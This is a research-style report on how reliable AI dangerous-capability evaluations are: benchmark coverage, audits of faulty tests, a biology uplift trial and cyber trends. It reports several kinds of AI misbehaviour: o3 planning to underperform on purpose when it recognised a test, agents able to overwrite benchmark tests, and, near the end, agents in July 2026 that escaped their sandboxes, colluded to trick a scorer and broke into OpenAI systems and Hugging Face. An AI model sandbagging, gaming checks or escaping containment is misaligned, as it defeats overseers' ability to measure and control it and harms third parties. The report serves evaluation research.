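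Evaluators could avoid this problem by keeping unsolved, threat-relevant items in a separate group and running them on every new model. These items would not affect the current ranking, but a single success could justify a closer look.

### Predicting one evaluation from others

Vaccaro and colleagues proposed using benchmark scores to predict the results of uplift trials. Zhu tested whether benchmarks can predict one another, using four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use as targets. For each target, Zhu used some models to learn how its scores related to scores on the other eleven benchmarks, then predicted the target scores of the remaining models.

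| Information used | Typical error, in standard deviations | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.433 | 81% |

The average of the other benchmarks removed about 59% of the squared error that remained after predicting from release date and size, so it captured real differences between models as well as the trend over time. Using three factors did slightly better than the average with linear methods, but worse when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

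An error of 0.474 is still large for judging a single model. If the errors are normally distributed and the average of the other benchmarks puts a model at the 50th percentile, the 95% range runs from about the 18th percentile to the 82nd. With three factors, the range is about the 20th to the 80th. A prediction like this could help evaluators decide which models to test first, but it couldn't replace a test of a specific dangerous skill.

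The test was also fairly easy. When Zhu predicted one work benchmark, the predictors included the other three, and all the models came from a single snapshot of the leaderboard. Zhu also had target benchmark scores for most of the models, whereas evaluators have few controlled trial outcomes to learn from.

Predicting the scores of later models is harder. Pimpale and colleagues tried this for AI agents in 2025 and backtested their methods by comparing forecasts made from older data with known results. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) shows how little public data there can be for such work. Its record of 62 AI systems includes training computing power for 43 and time horizons for 26. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Only seven systems have both figures, so any estimate of how horizons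 grow with computing power would be based on those seven.

Changes to a test also complicate forecasting. METR, a non-profit that measures these time horizons, released a new version of its task suite in January 2026, and Costa compared seven systems that had taken both versions. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it tended to be about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake part of the change in the test for faster progress.

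### What 194,955 questions leave out

Factor analysis can only describe abilities that the benchmarks test. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says developers should consider when assessing severe risks. They found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. Only 5 questions were about autonomy, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 about offensive cyber skills. More than 100,000 were about hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact.

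The zeros are less surprising in view of the six benchmarks in the audit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 academic and professional subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 |

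None of these six benchmarks is a dedicated test of dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and maths benchmarks, which they considered less relevant to safety. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic had used it. The audit therefore shows that widely used general benchmarks can't be relied on to cover dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't show that nobody tests them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on capabilities that could lead to loss of control as scattered and unevenly evaluated.

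The exact counts are also uncertain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the questions, and the researchers checked its labels against those of experts for 597 of them. Agreement on capabilities was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if only 31 of the 194,955 questions concern offensive cyber skills, a sample of this size would contain about 0.1 of them on average. The check therefore provides almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognised the rarest categories, which are the ones that matter here.

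The large total is also misleading. MMLU's standard test has about 14,000 questions, so most of the 115,700 counted for it probably come from training material distributed with the test. Many of the questions counted under hallucination are ordinary factual questions, because a wrong answer can count as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues also assigned 844 questions to loss of control, but 813 of these were about misalignment with human values and mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer all 813 correctly and still be able to evade its overseers.

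### Many results from one source

A collection can also contain many results that come from only a few organisations. Costa counted 71 substantive quantitative observations in his record, 62 of which were benchmark results. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71, or 73%. To summarise this concentration, Costa used

effective number of sources = 1/Σ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is source j's share of the observations. If ten sources each supplied a tenth, the result would be 10. Costa's 71 observations came from 16 sources but were equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented ones.

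If METR's tasks favoured a skill that matters little in practice, all 52 observations would share the error. Costa says he isn't criticising METR, whose detailed documentation made the audit possible.

The 52 observations may contain even less separate information than their number suggests. For each of 26 systems, METR reports the task lengths at which the system succeeds half the time and 80% of the time. These pairs would account for all 52 observations, and each pair comes from the same test runs.

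The figure of 1.85 applies only to Costa's record. The study is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems partly to relate computing power to capability, for which METR's horizons were a natural measure. A record built for another purpose could have a very different mix. The formula also treats different sources as fully separate, although two organisations could use the same tasks or the same language model as a grader.

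Studies of the general factor also draw on overlapping data. Two recent analyses used data from Artificial Analysis, and Kearns used the same leaderboard as Ilić and Gignac. The studies' agreement is good evidence about those leaderboards but weaker evidence about AI evaluations in general.

### Number, variety and coverage

A set of evaluations can be improved by increasing its number, variety or coverage, and one can increase without the others. Another thousand multiple-choice questions on general knowledge would increase the number but probably add little variety or coverage. A set has variety if results on its tests don't predict one another. Three good tests, one each on virology, network intrusion and evading oversight, would add coverage of areas that the 194,955 questions barely test.

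A test may add coverage even when its scores closely track those of another test. Suppose virology and network intrusion scores rise together across all current models because both depend on general capability. A curator looking only at the correlation might drop the virology test as redundant. If a developer then trained a model specifically on biological data, its virology skill could rise without its intrusion skill, and the intrusion test would not detect the change.

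The opposite mistake is to treat noise as variety. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would not correlate with any other, and by that standard it would look like the most distinctive test in the set. Zhu suggests that people who build a new benchmark check whether it forms a separate factor and whether other benchmarks can predict its scores. They should also repeat the test on the same models, because low correlations are evidence of a distinct skill only if the scores are repeatable. A test with a reliability of 0.5 can't correlate above 0.71 with any other measure, even one of exactly the same ability.

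When no model has a capability yet, every model scores zero on a test of it, so the test's correlation with other tests can't be calculated. Evaluators have to judge the test by what its tasks require and whether an attacker would need the same skills. Once they have a sound test for a capability, they can use correlations to remove repetitive items from it and spend the time saved on capabilities that have no test.

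## What audits of individual evaluations found

Vetting an evaluation means checking that its scores are accurate and reflect the ability its designers meant to measure. It consists of six kinds of checks.

| Check | How evaluators do it | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer keys and scorers | Experts work through the tasks and run right and wrong answers through the scorer | The scorer fails a correct answer |
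| Leaked items | Evaluators prompt models to recall tasks or solutions | A model saw the answers in training |
| Transcripts | Reviewers read what the model did at each step | The model took a shortcut, or a broken tool stopped it |
| Repeatability | Evaluators rerun the test and have a second grader mark the same answers | The score depends on chance or on the grader |
| Human baseline | People attempt the same tasks under stated conditions | "Human level" is higher or lower than designers assumed |
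| Relevance | Reviewers compare the tasks with a definition of the ability | The score mostly reflects some other skill |

### Two audits of coding tasks

SWE-bench is a benchmark of faults that developers have already fixed in open-source software. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests taken from the developers' fix. In 2024, OpenAI had 1,699 of these problems each reviewed by three software engineers, and kept 500 as a curated set called SWE-bench Verified.

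OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged. They found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description left open. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix using another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. In one case, the original developer had fixed three issues at once, but the description covered only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

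The 59.4% figure covers problems that good models keep failing, which are the most likely to be faulty, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the auditors did not recheck the other 362. If nobody could pass the 82 without luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but 80.9% could mean that a model had solved 97% of the sound problems. Progress may have seemed to slow partly because the faulty problems limited how high a score could go.

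OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

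Models had meanwhile raised the pass rate on these tasks from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best model failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Some of those passes may be genuine, because some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, and a complete fix would pass those tests just as an incomplete one would. Others may be lucky guesses or solutions memorized during training.

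A second audit had a similar result. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, so it has an interest in the result. It also counted attempts, whereas OpenAI counted tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Expert authors and wrong answers

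FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished maths problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) write in *FrontierMath* that they developed it with over 60 mathematicians, and that other experts checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 problems had errors.

A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

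The later estimate of the error rate is about eight times the first. The benchmark grew after 2024, and the two reviews may have counted errors differently. But if the error rate stayed the same, the second reviewers in 2024 noticed only about one faulty problem in eight.

Reputation and expert authorship are therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. The Fields Medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers commented on how hard FrontierMath's problems looked when it came out, but even an extremely hard problem can have a wrong answer in the key. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified had been through three independent reviews, more than most benchmarks get.

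Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, reports that correcting the errors raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly intact. The faulty version would therefore have been nearly as useful for finding out which model was best at maths. It would have been less useful to a developer checking whether a model had reached a capability threshold, which depends on the level of the score, because the errors made every model look weaker than it was.

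Another option is to have a computer check the reasoning. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 problems for which models submit proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can verify. However, if a problem is mistranslated into Lean, a valid proof of the wrong statement would count as a success. AI wrote the Lean versions of 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch AI was still seeking experts to review them.

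### Shortcuts, obstacles and transcripts

Evaluations of agents can go wrong in more ways, because agents work through many steps with tools. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a sound test in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the scorer should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven broke the first condition, seven broke the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table gives four of these cases and one from a cybersecurity benchmark that the researchers repaired.

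| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and the scorer accepts an agent that does nothing | An idle agent passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the benchmark's own tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The scorer tries too few kinds of input | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | Score of one leading agent 28 points too low |
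| CVE-Bench | Two scoring faults, one of which counted attack commands that might never have run | Scores about 33 points too high before the repair |

The idle agent on τ-bench did better than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

Reading transcripts can uncover such faults, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* collects cases from several organisations. Some scores were too high, for example because agents in security exercises found the hidden text in online blogs instead of breaking into anything. Other scores were too low. A scoring bug in one of METR's task suites lowered the result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and an overly strict marking rule on another benchmark lowered the result for Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often raised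 performance by over 10%. Graders have also counted refusals as failures, which in a test of dangerous capabilities would make a model that declines to help appear unable to.

The same paper examines τ-bench's airline tasks again, this time counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of what the best agents could do. The benchmark's scores were therefore too high for an agent that did nothing and too low for competent agents, and an average score would not have revealed either problem.

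### Leaked items

An item has leaked if the task or its solution was in a model's training data. To look for leaks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. This is strong evidence of a leak, but a failure to reproduce the text is weaker evidence that there was none, because a model may have learned something useful from a solution without being able to recite it.

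Leaks can also hide other faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced that option. The faulty test would have lowered the score, but the leak raised it, so the total looked plausible.

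Evaluators can stop a model from looking up answers during the test. In the runs that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes, the model has no network access and the evaluators delete all later changes from the project's history. Neither step removes what the model learned in training. Keeping tasks private works better, but only if the developer can't access them. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions, and Besiroglu and colleagues disclose that it could see the solutions to all but 50, which were held back.

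When a test for dangerous capabilities leaks, the resulting error is usually on the cautious side, because the leak makes a model look more capable than it is. But once models can recall the answers, higher scores are no longer evidence that they have become more capable.

### Repeatability and human baselines

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. These percentages are approximate because when two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities.

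When people or language models grade answers, evaluators need to know how often two graders agree beyond chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, so raw agreement of 85% would be little better than chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement figure corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers by hand, so the share may differ across the field. The preprint also cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

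Whether a model outperforms humans depends on how the human baseline is defined. In a competition described in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19% of a small selection of problems, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. The article estimated that a fair baseline for the full benchmark would be 30–50%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, which is above the average team's score but below the other two figures. Later models have scored far higher than all of these, but the choice of baseline still matters for any threshold that refers to human performance. For example, a model might easily outdo a novice at a laboratory task and still fall short of a team of specialists.

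### Whether the task represents the ability

A test can have correct answers, no leaks and a consistent scorer, and still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers they reviewed defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some tasks from data that were easy to obtain, which can bias the result. For instance, exam questions for students without calculators use easy numbers, so a good score on them does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

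The review recommends choosing tasks by random or stratified sampling and notes that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run. This supports curated sets, as long as the curators know what the full range of tasks looks like.

Comparing benchmarks can reveal a misleading label. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* sorted 39 safety benchmarks under seven concepts, such as bias and refusal. Benchmarks under the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. A broader set has a clear advantage here, since a single test per concept leaves nothing to compare it with.

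In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, three raters judged each of 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-replication. None of the studies was rated highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The paper suggests that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test realistic enough to earn a high rating.

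### Saturation and measurement ceilings

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them, as happened with the Cybench tasks that Claude Mythos Preview solved. A test can saturate well below 100% when some of its problems are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified.

METR's time horizons have a different kind of ceiling. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. If a model solves three of five long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Adding two hundred short tasks would hardly improve the estimate, because a strong model would solve nearly all of them.

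Adding tests helps with saturation only if some of the new tests are harder. Evaluators who gather fifty benchmarks from the same period may find that a single new model scores near the maximum on all of them.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness could affect many tests at once, because a model that recognises tests in general and holds back would score lower on all of them. Not all models would do this, and the distortion might well be greatest for the most capable ones, which would hide the models that evaluators most need to identify.

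The evidence so far is mixed. Beyond the rise in awareness that Bengio and colleagues report, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a case in which o3 proposed, in its written reasoning, to answer physics questions wrongly on purpose, reasoning that a very good result would count against it. In another case, the model considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Its score alone would not have revealed that it had considered underperforming.

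*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* is more sceptical about situational awareness, a broader property that covers a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. It calls the property "weakly implausible" on the available evidence, mainly because the best-designed study found evidence against it. That judgement is sensitive to how strictly the raters scored the studies, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so it would be unwise to rely on the judgement for current models.

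Varied tests could reveal a problem here that more tests of the same kind would miss. If some tests of a skill are obviously artificial and others closely resemble ordinary work, a much lower score on the artificial ones gives evaluators a reason to investigate. If all ten tests were obviously artificial, the model's scores would be similar across them and evaluators would see no such gap.

### Which defects a larger set dilutes

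Errors in individual items only partly cancel out in a large collection, because a wrong answer key or an overly strict scorer nearly always lowers the score. Suppose the share of broken tasks varies evenly from 0 to 40% across benchmarks, with an average of 20%. If a model answers everything correctly, its score on one benchmark has a standard deviation of about 12 points. Its average over 25 independent benchmarks has a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, but is centred on 80% instead of 100%. Using more benchmarks therefore makes the error more predictable but does not remove it. Evaluators who know the average share of broken tasks can correct for it, and they may not need to if they only want to rank models.

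| Defect | Usual effect on capability scores | What adding more evaluations does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and overly strict scorers | Too low | Evens out the differences between tests but leaves the average too low |
| Lenient scorers and shortcuts | Too high | Evens out the differences but leaves the average too high |
| Leaked items | Too high | Helps little if the new tests come from the same public sources |
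| Poor tools or too little effort | Too low | Doesn't help if the same team uses the same set-up |
| Saturation | Too low for the strongest models | Helps only if the new tests are harder |
| Evaluation awareness | Too low if the model holds back | Helps mainly if some tests resemble real use |

Evaluators can't count on defects that raise scores to offset those that lower them. The two don't offset each other at all when any single test can trigger an alarm, because a lenient scorer causes false alarms and a strict one causes missed warnings.

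### What vetting costs

Published figures allow only a rough estimate of the expert time involved. The original vetting of SWE-bench Verified took 5,097 reviews to produce 500 accepted problems, about ten each. OpenAI doesn't say how long a review took. If it was an hour, each accepted problem took about ten hours of engineers' time. Many of the accepted problems were still faulty. The second audit took at least another 828 reviews, and the audit of SWE-bench Pro took 1,430.

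Harder tasks take longer to check. Epoch AI says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. If checking a problem meant solving it again, at eight hours each, the original 350 problems would take 2,800 hours. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post, reports that mathematicians were paid around $300–1,000 for contributing problems, but doesn't give a price for checking them. Human baselines for long tasks also take many hours to collect. One human attempt at each of a hundred 16-hour tasks would take 1,600 hours.

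Some checks need hardly any expert time. Zhu and colleagues recommend running an automatic reference solution on every task to confirm that the task is solvable. They also recommend looking into odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the fault in τ-bench in an afternoon. Evaluators could run checks like these on every evaluation in a broad ensemble.

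AI reviewers may also lower the cost of deeper checks. They flagged the FrontierMath errors that expert reviewers had missed. On SWE-bench Pro, though, engineers judged that the main fault was tests that checked too little in 9.4% of tasks, while AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. A set vetted mostly by AI might therefore contain many tests that are too easy to pass.

Reviewing a sample of tasks from a large collection of benchmarks takes less work than a full audit. Three reviews each of 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of fifty benchmarks would take 4,500 reviews, fewer than OpenAI used for one benchmark. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, the estimate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a fairly sound benchmark from a very poor one. However, sampling doesn't fix the broken tasks, and reviewers can miss most of the errors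 in a sample, as FrontierMath's early estimate of 1 in 20 shows.

Expert time is probably most useful on tests that are the only ones covering a threat route. If one of ten network intrusion tests has a broken scorer, its results will differ from those of the other nine, and somebody may investigate. If the only virology test marks correct answers wrong, every model will look harmless at virology, and there will be no other virology results to compare against.

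## How evaluation results compared with trials, later models and incidents

Vetting can show that a virology test marks answers correctly, but evaluators need outcomes from outside the test to learn whether a high score means that a model could help someone make a virus. The few such outcomes so far are mainly a laboratory trial with novices, the results of new AI models compared with earlier trends, and a break-in by AI agents in July 2026.

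### Three biology benchmarks

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. The most common tests were three public benchmarks.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions, often with images, about how to fix virology procedures that have gone wrong. Its writers looked for questions that depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how people rarely write down, and that can't be answered by searching online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

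LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant in biology. Its multiple-choice questions cover laboratory protocols, genetic sequences and scientific figures. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, was built partly to help researchers remove such knowledge from models.

Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it concentrates on practical problems in working with animal viruses. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model must find errors inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Many WMDP questions resemble those in a science quiz. VCT was also the only one of the three that leading models had not largely saturated by June 2025. These are good reasons, but they come from reading the questions.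 Ho and Berg had no measured outcomes to check the ranking against.

Ho and Berg argued that low scores on such benchmarks are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous. By mid-2025 the scores were high. Anthropic had just added stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. They thought the decision was largely justified, even though they did not think the existing evaluations were strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon with a model's help.

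### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether high benchmark scores lead to success in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with objectives and a stocked laboratory but no protocols.

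The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus widely used in gene therapy. Together, the tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose this outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

Experts and superforecasters had forecast the results in a companion survey, and the researchers had made their own assumptions when they decided how large the trial should be.

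| Measure | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence, experts' and superforecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Cell culture task alone, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The survey's prediction for unaided novices was a little high. If their true success rate had been 12%, about 9% of such trials would have five or fewer successes. The prediction for novices with models was much further off. If their true success rate had been 27%, about one trial in a million would have four or fewer successes.

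Language models did seem to help with parts of the work. Participants who had them succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 stages tracked, more of them reached the stage. Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, including a pipetting exercise and a measurement task outside the core sequence. They estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

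The group with models did worse at only one stage, completing the DNA assembly. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, yet the researchers had selected them partly for their scores on VCT, the protocol section of LAB-Bench and a benchmark of DNA assembly problems. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks that experts write in technical language may overstate how useful a model is to a novice, who may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. VCT questions often include images, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

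### What the null result leaves open

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The ratio predicted in the survey, 27/12 or 2.25, falls inside that interval. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against the predicted number of successes with models than against the predicted uplift.

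This uncertainty makes it hard to score evaluations against trials. Suppose a comparison's outcome was whether novices succeed at least twice as often with a model as without it. Even after eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people, the pooled estimate implies about a 13% chance that the true uplift on a typical task is that large, if the uncertainty is lognormal. The organisers therefore could not record a certain yes or no.

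The null result doesn't refute the benchmarks either. All the models in the trial came from the leading companies and had high scores, so the trial cannot show whether a model with a higher score gives novices more help. Models from 2023 might have given no help, while these helped by a factor of 1.4. If so, the benchmarks tracked uplift correctly, and people made the error when they converted scores into success rates. Researchers could test this by including weaker models, and could compare VCT with LAB-Bench by choosing models that do well on one and badly on the other. Hong's trial supplies one data point for the regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

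The trial also does not show how much today's models would help. It ended in August 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only from the 28th day. Novices may also have become better at using models since then. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), SecureBio concludes that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. This conclusion comes from evaluations and concerns experts more than novices, but it is a reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

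The trial could have been easier or harder than a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain equipment or carry one product through the whole process, and the researchers simplified the DNA assembly. But participants had only eight weeks, less time than a determined attacker would have.

Still, the trial is evidence against very large effects with the models of that time. When testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a fivefold uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that unaided participants were assumed to score 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale ends at 100%. A fivefold uplift is also well above the upper limit of 2.62 in Hong's pooled analysis, although planning and laboratory work are different tasks.

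### A cyber trend that later models exceeded

Forecasts about later AI systems are easier to check, because new models appear every few months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the UK institute estimated its doubling times of eight and then 4.7 months. The institute measures the length of each task in a set of self-contained cyber exercises by how long an expert would need. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, with a fixed limit on how much text the model may process. This length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

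The revision in February 2026 made a large difference to forecasts. A 16-minute horizon grows to 45 minutes in a year if it doubles every eight months, and to 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied.

AISI checked how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, which gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range reflects only one source of uncertainty. AISI's estimate three months earlier had been far outside it, and the next two leading models did not fit it. A forecaster who took the range as the full uncertainty about future progress would have been badly overconfident. AISI says that the fitted curve is not a prediction, so it would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast by the institute, but others could easily have used the trend to make forecasts.

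A second set of tests showed a similar trend but did not predict the jump. The institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks for the period before Mythos Preview. The two sets of tasks differ but measure related skills in many of the same models. Their agreement is good evidence of how fast those models had improved, but weaker evidence about the next model, because a new training method could raise both series at once.

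The institute's tests, like METR's, have a ceiling, so they could not measure the size of the jump. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the limit on text.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The institute also has a few much more demanding tests, called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a simulated company network. One, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps.

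| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.6 System Card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.6 System Card |

Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the same model at a later stage of training, so a result for one version can be out of date before the company releases another.

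AISI had only two ranges at the time, too few to estimate a trend, but they remained informative after models had solved nearly all of the shorter exercises. According to the system card, AISI judged from the ranges that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had given it access and told it to attack. AISI added that real networks are larger and more complex.

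### The Hugging Face breach

The closest thing to a real-world outcome was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running cyber evaluations of its own models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had directed them to do this. They were trying to get better results on ExploitGym, a very difficult benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks.

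Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages, mostly to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI adds that they were trying to get around a check that its version of the scorer didn't include.

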